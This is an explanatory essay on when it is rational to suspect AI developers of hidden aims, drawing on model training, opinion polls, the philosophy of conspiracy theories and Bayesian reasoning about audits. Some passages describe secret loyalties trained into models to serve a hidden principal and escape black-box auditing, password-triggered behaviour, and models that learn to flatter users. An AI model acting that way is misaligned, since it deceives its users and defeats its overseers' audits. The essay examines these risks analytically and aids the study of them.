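# When it is rational to suspect AI developers of hidden intentions, and what evidence would dispel the suspicion

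## What do people suspect AI developers of?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies that build and run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their products answer questions about medicine and politics, write software and carry out tasks online, but very few of the people who rely on them can inspect how they work. So people suspect that the companies hide their real aims, put hidden instructions in their products, or build models that secretly serve someone other than the user.

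Judging such a suspicion requires some knowledge of how a company shapes a model's behavior, because each method leaves different evidence.

### How a developer shapes a model

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict how a piece of text continues. The weights start out random, so the first output is gibberish. The developer then runs the model over an enormous collection of text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the predictions would have been slightly better. The model picks up facts and opinions from the text rather than having them typed in, so the developer already influences the model by choosing the text, though not precisely.

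The result can continue any document but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further. Staff collect sample answers and train the model to produce similar ones. Then the model writes many answers of its own, people or other programs score them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage gives a chatbot its manners, its refusals and much of its apparent outlook, so whoever writes the scoring rules has a lot of power. Some companies publish a document describing the behaviour they want (OpenAI has a "model spec", Anthropic a "constitution"), but the finished model can fail to behave that way.

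Other methods change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Before each conversation the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that users usually do not see. It might give today's date, ask for short answers or rule out certain subjects, and an engineer can rewrite it in minutes. A business that rents a model for its own app normally adds instructions too, so an odd answer in a shopping app may be due to the shop rather than the developer. Separate programs called filters check what goes into the model and what comes out, and can block either. Most people use the model over the internet, so the company can also swap in a new version overnight, sometimes under the same product name. Only people who have downloaded the weights, which some developers allow, have a copy that the company cannot change remotely.

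Suppose a chatbot gives a glowing account of a tax policy that its owner supports. The training text may have been full of writing by the owner's admirers. The scoring rules may have rewarded praise, the system prompt may have included an instruction to give it, or a filter may have blocked a less favorable draft. Last week's version might have answered differently. The policy may also be a good one, and the user sees the same paragraph in every case.

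### Four objects of suspicion

People might be suspicious of an AI company's real motives, undisclosed instructions in its product, objectives trained into the model, or the company's power to alter the model later. It helps to separate these suspicions because evidence that settles one can be irrelevant to another.

The first suspicion is about motives. When a company says that it builds AI to cure disease, or that it publishes warnings because it is worried, people suspect that it wants something else. The relevant evidence is the ordinary evidence of business history: internal messages, testimony from people who were present when decisions were made, lobbying records, and above all what the company does when its stated aim would cost it money. No test of the model bears on this. Companies, like people, also have mixed motives, so there may be no single "real" one to uncover.

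Undisclosed instructions are easier to investigate because they are text stored on a server, and a copy can leak. Users sometimes get a chatbot to recite its system prompt. This is suggestive but not proof, since the model can make up a plausible prompt or follow an instruction to withhold the real one. If the company publishes the prompt, users may still doubt that the published version is the one in use. Server records would settle that. Outsiders can partly check by giving the published prompt to the bare model, where the developer sells access to it, and comparing its answers with the product's.

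If training has put an objective into a model's weights, the product may contain no incriminating sentence, and nobody can work out an aim simply by reading billions of numbers. The evidence has to come from the training records, the staff who chose the data and scoring rules, the model's behaviour across many situations, or technical study of its internal workings. Questioning the model is the easiest of these methods and probably the weakest.

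A separate worry is that a developer could alter the model later, even if it has done nothing wrong so far. A hospital might accept that today's model contains nothing hidden and still ask about next month's. A perfect test result today doesn't answer that question, which depends on who holds the weights, who can push an update, whether the customer would notice one, and what the contract forbids. Proof that a company *could* change a model is still weak evidence that it has done so or plans to.

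### Hidden objectives, with and without a culprit

A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues and that nobody has disclosed to its users or overseers, whether or not anyone intended it. Such an aim can be unintended because training often teaches something slightly different from what the developer had in mind. For example, if the people scoring answers tend to prefer agreement, the model can learn to flatter, which the developer did not want and may not know about. Researchers call this kind of gap misalignment. The behaviour is real and may do harm, but a user who concludes that the developer planned it is mistaken.

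A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that someone deliberately put into a model to serve a particular person or body, called the model's principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper urging computer scientists to study the problem, lists a hostile state, an executive at an AI company, or some other powerful actor as possible principals. A foreign agent or a single well-placed employee could insert the objective without the company's knowledge, in which case the company's denial would be sincere but false.

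Such a loyalty can be narrow, with a particular password triggering one fixed action, or broad, with the model looking for chances to help its principal in everything it does. Researchers have already trained loyalties into openly downloadable models that escape black-box auditing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

An AI model can serve a principal without being sinister, as when a shop's chatbot recommends the shop's goods and customers know why. The paper says that law, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer documents openly, whereas a secret loyalty is designed to escape all three. But unlike misalignment that nobody designed, a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, so investigators can list the plausible principals and check whether the model treats any of them better than comparable people or firms.

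Even when a model's behaviour is public, it is hard to tell whether the developer intended it. The paper cites xAI's Grok, a deployed model that sometimes consulted Elon Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI called this behaviour unintended. Suspicion can also become fair after an accident. If a company discovers an unwanted objective that it did not plant in its model and keeps quiet about it, the company is now hiding something, and it is fair to suspect its motives.

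### Three suspicions

Three examples give these distinctions something to work on.

Some people suspect that a company has told its model to favour its owner's views. Taken literally, this is a claim about an undisclosed instruction. Such an instruction would require only a handful of people and perhaps one sentence of text, and a leak could quickly confirm it. If the system prompt turns out to contain no such instruction, a believer may claim instead that the company *trained* the preference in. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is a different one and needs its own evidence.

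Some people suspect that AI developers warn about the dangers of AI to win favourable regulation. The public facts are hardly in dispute, but people disagree about the motives. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. On the suspicious view, established firms want rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot.

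Related versions of this suspicion do not all fit together. *Why people don't trust AI and what to do about it*, a letter to people working in the field, blames leading companies for hyping danger as marketing, to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful. The letter also complains that public anger at AI makes laws that hamper its development more likely, which would work against a scheme to win favourable laws. President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). A hoax requires the warnings to be false and the speakers to know it. The regulatory suspicion requires neither, because an executive could believe a warning and also notice that the resulting law would suit the company.

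Some people suspect that all the AI laboratories are jointly hiding a conscious machine. This is a much larger claim than that one company is withholding awkward findings about one model, because the laboratories compete fiercely and any of them might gain by exposing the others. Researchers also have no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious, that is, whether it has experiences of its own. A laboratory could therefore hide strange behaviour, or a heated internal argument about it, but could hardly hide a settled fact. The suspicion fits the four objects poorly, since it alleges concealed knowledge about a machine and need not involve the machine's aims. The closest match is the company's motives, including what it knows and why it would keep quiet.

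### How widespread is the distrust?

Distrust of the people who run AI companies is very common, at least in the United States. In August, *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) reported a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent industry leaders to act responsibly. A majority distrusted each of them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 65% distrusting him. The figure was around 75% for both Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, and 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir.

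The participants were aged 18 to 34, a detail that TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) includes but Lahiri's article omits. Young Americans view AI more negatively than older ones. In the October poll that ABC News ran with the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 57% of all adults. Gallup's slightly older *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of all adults, but only 20% of those under 30, trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That question covers every business that uses AI, not just the developers. The CNBC numbers therefore probably overstate distrust among adults in general, though most adults may well share it. In an opinion piece, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) writes that most American voters do not trust AI companies'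 leaders to decide in society's best interests.

Other polls asked about AI companies' conduct rather than their character. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of US adults were worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. People seem less sure who should write them, since only 36% of the young adults in the CNBC poll thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI.

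The most fully documented survey is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in August and based on interviews with 1,320 adults in June and July, with a margin of error of 3.48 percentage points. In it, 68% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Among Democrats, 80% said too little, as did 58% of Republicans. But people can want more regulation and still think the companies are perfectly honest, and the questionnaire has no question about trust in them.

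Nor is distrust of the makers the same as dislike of the technology. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a survey of 1–5 October, found views of AI almost evenly split, 46% favourable to 45% unfavourable, and warmer than a month before. AI firms are not uniquely disliked either. Three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular in YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

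None of these questions mentions concealment. Someone can refuse to trust an executive to act responsibly because the executive seems reckless or openly greedy, or has the wrong politics. Some questions are about ability. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), from September, concerns whether companies can control their models and keep people from using them to hack confidential data. A person with no confidence in this may think the companies mean well but lack the ability. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), from November, is worded more bluntly, but it still combines honesty with judgement and competence.

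People can distrust the leaders of AI companies without believing they have a hidden plan. Most people who do believe in one presumably also distrust the leaders, so the share who report distrust in polls is a rough upper limit on the share who believe in a hidden plan. That limit is high, and the true share could be anywhere below it.

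## Is it irrational to suspect a conspiracy?

Anyone who accuses an AI company of a hidden plan is likely to have the accusation dismissed as a conspiracy theory. Most philosophers who write about conspiracy theories use the term neutrally, for any explanation that says a group secretly acted together, and such an explanation may well be true. In this sense the accepted account of the September 11 attacks is a conspiracy theory, since the hijackers plotted in secret. Philosophers have argued for three decades about whether belonging to this class, or to some narrower one, counts against a theory before anyone has looked at its evidence.

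### Popper's objection and Pigden's reply

The dismissive view goes back to a few pages by the philosopher Karl Popper, who attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. Popper thought this view was left over from religion, with powerful men replacing Homer's gods. He argued that people's plans conflict and have effects they never foresaw, so nobody designed most of what happens in society. He accepted that conspiracies exist but thought they were rare and had little effect.

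Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories*, agrees with Popper's criticism but argues that nobody holds the theory Popper criticizes. Nobody believes that every social event comes from a plot, that plotters need no money or office, or that plots always succeed. Even a paranoid politician schemes against his enemies because he thinks their schemes can fail. Rejecting this general theory also doesn't refute particular conspiracy theories, because the world could be full of plots and Popper would still be right, provided that some things had other causes.

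Pigden uses history to answer the remaining, weaker claim that conspiracies are too rare or too futile to matter. Every coup needs a conspiracy, and some coups succeed. In 1688 a group of English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade, William raised an army without revealing its purpose, and leading officers of King James II arranged in advance to desert him. Failed plots matter too, as when the 1991 attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev brought down the Soviet state that the plotters wanted to save. Even if conspirators are disappointed in the long run, so is nearly everyone else, and their disappointment does not show that they never conspired.

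Pigden also gives an example of someone using the label "conspiracy theory" in place of an argument. During the Spycatcher trial in Australia, over a former British intelligence officer's memoirs, a lawyer suggested to the British cabinet secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong, that the government had let a safely conservative writer publish an earlier book of secrets. Armstrong replied that this was "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and quite untrue, but Pigden thinks it was probably true.

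Pigden's argument is stronger than Popper's, but Popper is partly right. The fact that a result benefits someone is poor evidence that they planned it. A chatbot that praises its owner, for example, may have picked up the praise from its training text without the owner intending it.

### The price of keeping a theory alive

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, looked for a feature that separates unwarranted conspiracy theories from the rest. The theories people scoff at contradict an official account, allege bad intentions, connect seemingly unrelated events and describe well-guarded secrets. They also rely on what Keeley calls errant data, meaning facts that the official account leaves unexplained or that seem to contradict it. But these features can't identify the unwarranted theories, because Watergate has all of them, and so does the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly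 sold arms to Iran and funded Nicaraguan rebels.

Keeley's main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed some 168 people. Timothy McVeigh, who was convicted of it, had driven away in a car without license plates, which seemed odd for someone who had planned such an attack. Doubters also pointed to early reports that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had received a warning, and that none of its staff were in the building. This led to a theory that the bureau had been watching the bombers, meant to catch them at the last moment, failed, and hid its role. Such theories are attractive because they explain everything the official story does, as well as the details that it leaves unexplained. Keeley replies that even the best theory *should* leave some data unexplained, because some of the data are false.

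Keeley disagrees with the common criticism that conspiracy theories are flawed because no evidence could ever refute them. People may try to avoid detection, as Richard Nixon did, whereas neutrinos are merely hard to detect. An investigator who dropped the Watergate theory at the first contrary evidence would have been wrong to do so, since some of that evidence came from the suspects.

Keeley argues that a conspiracy theory becomes harder to justify as it ages because it requires more and more distrust. Suppose someone believes that a few government agents plotted the Oklahoma City bombing. When the FBI investigates and reports no such plot, the believer has to conclude that the FBI is involved too. When reporters investigate and publish nothing, the believer has to distrust the press as well. But almost everything anyone knows, even that the platypus is a mammal, comes from trusting other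 people who checked. A believer who keeps extending this distrust ends up with no grounds for believing anything, including the news reports that the theory started from. Keeley gives Holocaust denial as an extreme case of such distrust.

In *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, Dentith (2022) amends Keeley's account by arguing that how thoroughly people have investigated a theory should count as well as how long it has lasted. Keeley judged the Oklahoma City theory only four years after the bombing, and many journalists probably dismissed the first Watergate stories for a good while too. A suspicion about an AI model can be years old without any outsider ever having had the access needed to test it, and such a suspicion is not yet mature in Keeley's sense.

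### Generalism and particularism

Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two sides of the debate in 2010, and Dentith and Tsapos (2024) quote their definitions in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*. Generalism is the view that "the rationality of conspiracy theories can be assessed without considering particular conspiracy theories". Particularists deny this and hold that each theory must be judged on its own evidence. Most philosophers who write on the subject call themselves particularists.

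Particularism and generalism about conspiracy theories are closer than they sound. Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, points out that particularists claim both that we should judge each theory on its evidence and that no generalisation about the class bears on whether to believe a member of it. A careful generalist disputes only the second claim, proposing a presumption against believing a conspiracy theory that good enough evidence can overcome. Generalists have given quite different accounts of where this presumption comes from.

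### Faults in the believer

In 2016 Quassim Cassam attributed belief in conspiracy theories to faults of character. He invented a man called Oliver, who thinks that elements of the US government were behind the September 11 attacks. Cassam explained this belief by Oliver's gullibility, cynicism and prejudice, which are not Oliver's own reasons for holding it. By 2019 Cassam considered character a side issue. He described "Conspiracy Theories", with capital letters, as speculative right-wing propaganda, and called Pigden and the philosopher David Coady "conspiracy apologists".

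Dentith (2023), in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, objects that Cassam gives no argument against Oliver's theory beyond calling it baseless and false, so he uses the vices to explain an error he has only assumed. Cassam also admits that lower-case conspiracy theories can be warranted, and those are the ones that Pigden and Coady defend. Both objections seem right. A gullible man can believe something true, and whether a system prompt contains a certain sentence does not depend on who is asking. The political diagnosis also fits suspicion of AI companies poorly, since distrust of their leaders is too common to belong to one party. Character does matter when deciding whom to listen to, because if the only person making an allegation believes every allegation he hears, his belief is very weak evidence for it.

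M. Giulia Napolitano makes a more precise proposal, which Dentith also discusses. She defines a conspiracy theory as a way of holding a belief, in which the believer is disposed to dismiss any evidence against the conspiracy. She calls such beliefs self-insulated and argues that nobody can rationally hold them.

The argument is hard to disagree with, but it applies to fewer people than it seems to. As Dentith points out, it does not apply to anyone who would change their mind in response to new evidence. Suppose two people think that a company has told its chatbot to favour its owner. One will drop the idea if the server records show no such instruction. The other will say that the company doctored the records, so only the second person's belief is self-insulated.

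But Keeley showed that discounting evidence is sometimes reasonable, and Noordhof offers a way to tell when. A theory predicts something observable only when combined with other assumptions. If the prediction fails, logic requires the believer to give up either the theory or the assumptions, so she may keep the theory and change the assumptions. Scientists often do this, but they then work out what else would be true if the theory and the new assumptions were right, and check. The believer is at fault if she changes her assumptions every time a prediction fails, only to explain away the failure, and never draws a new prediction from the change.

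Suppose someone believes that a company deliberately made its chatbot favour the company's owner, and that it did so through the system prompt. The real prompt then leaks without any such instruction, and she says the company must have done it through training instead. This revision is acceptable if she adds that the model should favour the owner even with no system prompt, and more than it favours comparable people, and if she will take a negative result seriously. It stops being acceptable if her only reply to a negative result is that the company must have anticipated the test.

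Lee Basham, a particularist, thinks this asks too much. He argues that a competent conspiracy would leave no traces, so finding none cannot rule one out, and we should remain agnostic. Noordhof replies that agnosticism is not the only alternative to belief. We can accept that a plot is possible and still think there probably isn't one, given how careless and disloyal people tend to be. He adds that known conspiracies show how conspiracies get exposed. This last point is weaker than he suggests, because we cannot count the ones that were never exposed.

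### The record of past theories

Keith Harris bases his presumption against conspiracy theories on their track record, an argument that Noordhof calls a pessimistic meta-induction. Harris counts something as a conspiracy theory only if it alleges a conspiracy and conflicts with what the relevant experts and investigators agree on. There are a great many such theories, about trivial events as well as major ones. When a container ship got stuck in the Suez Canal in 2021, for example, people soon linked it to Hillary Clinton. Many of these theories contradict each other, so they cannot all be true, and nearly all have turned out false. A new one therefore deserves a low probability before anyone examines it.

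The particularists Dentith and Basham argue instead that past conspiracies can help make a present allegation credible. Dentith's list of real conspiracies includes the US Atomic Energy Commission's concealment of the harm done by radioactive fallout in the 1950s. Such cases show that people often conspire, but they do not fully answer Harris's argument, which is about theories that informed people reject.

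Both inductions may be sound, but it is hard to know which one applies. The suspicion that a technology firm hid an embarrassing fact about its product looks much less plausible when classed with the belief that lizard people rule the world than when classed with cases of manufacturers hiding defects. By Harris's own definition, many suspicions about AI companies are not even conspiracy theories, because no body of independent experts has examined every chatbot and agreed that none has an instruction to favour its owner.

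In a talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's 2026 conference, the speakers discussed the claim that generalists, including Harris, ask only for a defeasible scepticism before the evidence comes in. They thought this framing misleading because such a modest view is much weaker than the one generalists present as their own. They have a point, since anyone who starts out doubtful and then gives the evidence a full hearing is doing roughly what particularists recommend.

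### The moral cost of accusing people

In *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*, Patrick Stokes (2018) argues partly from ethics. He accepts that we can't dismiss all conspiracy theories outright, but he thinks philosophers have focused too much on the theories as explanations in isolation. Conspiracy theorising is also a social practice with a history and recurring stories. That history can be a reason to reject some kinds of claim, such as stories that blame Jewish people for every misfortune.

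Every conspiracy theory accuses someone, as The Ethics Centre points out in *There's more to conspiracy theories than meets the eye*. The harm can go well beyond the accused. The same article mentions the hundreds of thousands of deaths attributed to HIV denialism under Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa. Stokes concludes that we should be reluctant particularists, who judge each theory individually but seldom start investigating one. The argument for reluctance in the letters of Dentith and Stokes (2024), *Corresponding Conspiracy Theory Theorists, Part III*, is that it defends an order in which conspiracy is "aberrant and exceptional".

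Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, objects that any such presumption tells us what to think before we have thought. Dentith worries about the opposite harm, that people will ignore powerful conspirators because someone has mislabeled the story. I think both sides are right about different acts. Moral concerns apply to what one says in public about particular people, and much less to what one thinks likely or whether one asks a question. For example, writing that a named engineer sabotaged a model could ruin that engineer, but asking the company to publish its system prompt accuses nobody.

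### Deference to people who know better

Few people can check the evidence about vaccines or collapsing towers themselves. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* starts from the fact that laypeople who reject a conspiracy theory almost always rely on a source they trust. Neil Levy used this dependence to argue for generalism in 2007, and according to Dentith, Harris's view of authority restates Levy's argument. Knowledge comes from a division of labour among people who specialise, check each other's work and publish. Someone who contradicts the institutions that do this work is betting that the mistake is theirs rather than his.

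Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025) argue in *Genuine Generalism* that a conspiracy theory, in the ordinary sense of the term, is by definition undermined by the testimony of "epistemic superiors", people better placed to know. Generalism follows from this definition. But each theory must still be assessed individually, as particularists hold, because someone has to find out whether the people contradicting it really are better placed to know.

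Kurtis Hagen, another particularist, suggests that when a conspiracy theory clashes with expert opinion, we may give the theory some credence and trust the experts somewhat less. Noordhof accepts this but thinks it would be a mistake to believe the theory. Basham objects that to know whether the experts are independent, we must know whether powerful people control who counts as an expert, which is itself a question about conspiracy. Noordhof grants that the presumption no longer holds where a government has such control, but he replies that totalitarian rule is hard to hide, so people who see no sign of it may assume that they do not live under it.

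Official sources sometimes have no better claim to knowledge than their critics. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* presents three such cases and argues that opposing an official account is irrational only if that account really is superior. Official bodies also promote conspiracy theories. *Rethinking conspiracy theories* (2022) criticises generalists for focusing on theories from outside dominant institutions. President Trump's description of AI warnings as a hoax would be one of the official theories they neglect, and holding high office does not make him an authority on the subject.

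### How much of this is about a word?

*Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism* (Boudry and Napolitano, 2023) argues that the dispute between generalists, who distrust conspiracy theories as a class, and particularists, who judge each one on its evidence, depends a lot on how "conspiracy theory" is defined. If the term covers any explanation that involves a secret plot, particularism is trivially true, because everyone accepts that Watergate was a real one. Generalism is trivially true if the term covers only unfounded theories about plots. Two people can therefore agree about every actual case and still disagree about which view is right. Boudry and Napolitano would rather ask whether the bad theories share common flaws, as "lumpers" suppose, or go wrong in their own separate ways, as "splitters" think.

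Dentith and Tsapos reply that particularists have argued for their definition. Anyone asking what, if anything, is wrong with believing conspiracy theories should not start with a definition that makes them bad. They also note that Hagen and Coady use a narrower definition, on which a conspiracy theory must oppose an official account, and still reject the general presumption. So the definition does not settle everything, but it settles enough to make "that's a conspiracy theory" useless as a criticism until the speaker says what else is wrong with the claim.

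### Two positions in the middle

Particularists have never thought all conspiracy theories equally good, and Dentith lists four features that make a theory suspect. It may be mature in Keeley's sense. It may repeat a story that has failed before, such as the claim, made after many mass shootings, that the government staged them. It may be fantastical. Or it may describe a plot that its members could profit from exposing, though none has. Each feature justifies only a weak suspicion that the theory is false, which is a reason to spend limited time on something else. A strong suspicion is justified only after somebody has investigated the theory.

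Noordhof approaches from the generalist side and arrives nearby. He also names four features:

- The theory contradicts an official story that has good support from recognised experts.
- Most of the relevant experts, counting only those who reached their views independently, hold something incompatible with it.
- Its defenders neutralise contrary evidence without proposing new tests.
- It lacks explanatory constraint, meaning that its defenders can invent motives to fit any behaviour at all.

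Psychology cannot yet predict in detail what a particular person will do, so we make sense of people by attributing beliefs and desires to them. These explanations are easy to produce, and they feel like understanding even when they are wrong. Friends who gossip about an acquaintance's motives usually know that they are guessing. Theories about the motives of suspected conspirators deserve at least as much caution, unless we know the people well or have a lot of observation and testimony about them.

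Noordhof thinks that someone who notices one of these features, and has no evidence strong enough to outweigh it, would be wrong to believe the theory and need not investigate before saying so. Dentith would say that the theory should be investigated last. The difference is small, since both allow that the theory may be true, that someone may have good reason to look into it, and that strong evidence would justify believing it.

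### Tests that both sides can accept

Although no philosopher in this debate has signed a joint list, the arguments leave six tests that neither camp has much reason to refuse.

1. The theory says who acted, what they did and what they kept secret. Its label counts neither for nor against it.
2. Some evidence points to this plot in particular, beyond a few loose ends and the fact that somebody benefited.
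3. When evidence goes against the theory, its defenders either give it up or change it in a way that brings a new test.
4. The theory does not need more and more people to be lying as investigators look and find nothing.
5. Competent people who are independent of the accused, and who have seen the evidence, do not reject it.
6. Its defenders keep suspicion, belief and public accusation apart, and demand more evidence for each step.

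It is reasonable to ask whether a company told its model to favour its owner's views, because the suspicion is specific, would require few people to lie, and has not been ruled out by independent experts. Believing it requires more evidence, something like a pattern of answers that favours the owner over comparable people and some sign that the company intended this. The main risk is that the suspicion becomes untestable, because a believer can shift the blame from the prompt to the training data and then to the filters without ever making a prediction that could be proved wrong.

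The suspicion that developers warn about AI to win favourable regulation is hard to assess because the suspected motive can fit anything a company does. A suspicious observer can read support for a strict law as an attempt to shut out smaller rivals, opposition as proof that the warnings were insincere, and silence as a sign of private lobbying. Because the explanation fits all three cases, none of them supports it. It is also unclear whether this behaviour amounts to a conspiracy. Companies that openly lobby for rules that suit them are pursuing their interests in public, while a conspiracy would require a hidden agreement or a concealed purpose. Internal messages or testimony could reveal one. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to suspect mixed motives but not to claim to know them.

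The theory that all the laboratories are jointly hiding a conscious machine does badly on almost every item on the list. It requires rival firms to keep each other's secret, and its defenders must add to the plot every new laboratory or outside researcher who reports no such machine. It also resembles the older theory that the US government is hiding aliens it recovered at Roswell. Dentith would rightly insist that this resemblance doesn't refute the theory and that new evidence should reopen the case. But without an agreed test for consciousness, its defenders cannot say exactly what the laboratories know, so the theory does badly even on the first item.

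### When the experts work for the suspects

Many of the people who know most about the largest AI models work for the companies that build them. If one of these experts says that their company's model has no hidden objective, it is not obvious that an outsider should defer to them, because they are also an employee.

Noordhof does not discuss AI, but on his account of independence, experts who agree only because one of them deferred to another do not count separately. A thousand employees who have all read the same internal report therefore add little to the word of the people who wrote it. Noordhof makes an exception for governments that control who counts as an expert, which applies only partly to AI companies. They cannot decide who gets a doctorate, but they control who sees the weights and training records, so a fully qualified outsider may have nothing to examine.

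How much a layperson should defer to experts depends on the question. University researchers can study the models whose weights are public, so a layperson should normally believe what they and company researchers agree on about how language models work in general. But if the question is whether one company's private model contains a hidden objective, nearly everyone who has seen the evidence may work for that company, and their agreement is then closer to a defendant's testimony than to a scientific consensus. Technical expertise doesn't help in judging what the executives really want, and a well-informed reporter may know more about that than an engineer.

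Competition between companies restores some independence, because engineers at a rival firm have a different employer, which might benefit from exposing a crooked product. But this helps only where the firms' interests diverge. They may all share an interest in exaggerating the dangers of AI, or in playing them down.

The circular reasoning Basham describes is easier to avoid with AI developers than in politics. To discount government scientists, one may have to assume that the government has corrupted science, which is the point in dispute. An AI researcher's employer is usually public knowledge, so an outsider can discount what the researcher says about that employer without assuming a conspiracy.

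Distrusting the employee's denial is not evidence of a conspiracy, though. Noordhof observes that worries about the motives of people in power can be good grounds for not believing the official story, but are "much more dubious grounds for believing a conspiracy theory". If the denial is worth nothing as evidence, hearing it should leave the outsider's beliefs unchanged. Working outside the company also does not make a critic an authority. For Noordhof, an authority need only be more reliable than the other sources available, and a biased engineer who has seen the training records may still be a better guide than an unbiased stranger who has not. If neither is reliable enough, the reasonable course is to withhold belief and look for someone who is competent, has access and does not depend on the company.

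## How much should a piece of evidence change a suspicion?

An employee's denial, a clean test result and five years without a leak are all evidence about whether an AI company is hiding something, but they deserve very different weight. Bayes' rule is the standard way in probability theory to calculate how much weight each deserves. The arithmetic is simple, and it helps to distinguish a person who discounts evidence for good reason from one who refuses to change their mind.

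### Bayes' rule

The easiest version uses odds. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective gives it odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When new evidence arrives, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence express how strongly the person already suspected the company. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. In symbols, with S for the suspicion and E for the evidence:

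P(S | E) / P(not S | E) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | not S)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | S) is the probability of the evidence given that the suspicion is true. A ratio above 1 raises the suspicion, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Both honest and rigged chatbots might praise their owners, but a user who notices such praise can easily forget the honest ones. If, for illustration, 90% of rigged chatbots and 60% of honest ones would praise the owner, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and a suspicion of 5% rises to about 7%.

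Bayes' rule does not supply the starting odds. A sensible starting point is how often similar suspicions have turned out to be true, though this again requires deciding which suspicions are similar.

### Why a denial changes so little

Suppose a newspaper accuses a company of training a secret loyalty into its model, and the company denies it. An innocent company would deny the charge because it is false, but a guilty one usually would too, since a confession could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. If 99% of innocent companies and 95% of guilty ones would issue a denial (again, illustrative figures), the likelihood ratio is 95/99, or about 0.96, so a suspicion of 5% falls to 4.8%.

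The public would learn more from a refusal to comment than from a denial. On the same figures, 5% of guilty companies and 1% of innocent ones would not deny the charge. That gives a likelihood ratio of 5, which would raise the suspicion from 5% to about 21%. A denial would be stronger evidence of innocence if guilty companies were less willing to issue one, for instance because lying carried a heavy legal penalty.

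During Watergate, for example, the Nixon administration's denials would have counted heavily against the conspiracy theory if the administration's word had been reliable. But as Poth and Dolega (2022) point out in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, the theory that the administration was covering up its role predicted the same denials. Reporters were therefore right to give the denials little weight. The denials weren't signs of guilt either, because innocent people deny accusations at least as often as guilty people do.

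### Testing a model: a worked example

Suppose that an auditor tests a model for hidden objectives. The test catches 60% of models that have one and raises a false alarm on 5% of models that don't. Before the test, an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that this model has one. These figures are illustrative, and only experiments can show how well real tests do.

If 100 of 2,000 models have a hidden objective, the test catches 60 of them and misses 40. Of the other 1,900 models, 95 set off a false alarm and 1,805 pass. In total, 1,845 models pass and 40 of them have a hidden objective, so a clean result should lower the outsider's suspicion from 5% to about 2.2%. Of the 155 models that set off the alarm, 60 have a hidden objective, so an alarm should raise the suspicion to about 39%.

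Calculating with odds gives the same answers. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is 40% divided by 95%, or about 0.42. For an alarm, the ratio is 60% divided by 5%, or 12, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 12 to 19.

After an alarm from this fairly good test, the model is still more likely innocent than guilty, because innocent models are so much more common that even a 5% error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. It is sensible to then run a different test. If that test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, a second alarm would raise the probability of guilt to about 88%.

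The results change a lot if the test is worse or the person is more suspicious to begin with. This table adds a test that catches only 10% of hidden objectives, with the same 5% false alarm rate, and a sceptic who starts out thinking a hidden objective is 50% likely.

| Suspicion before the test | Hidden objectives the test catches | Suspicion after a clean result | Suspicion after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
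| 5% | 60% | 2.2% | 39% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 50% | 10% | 49% | 67% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

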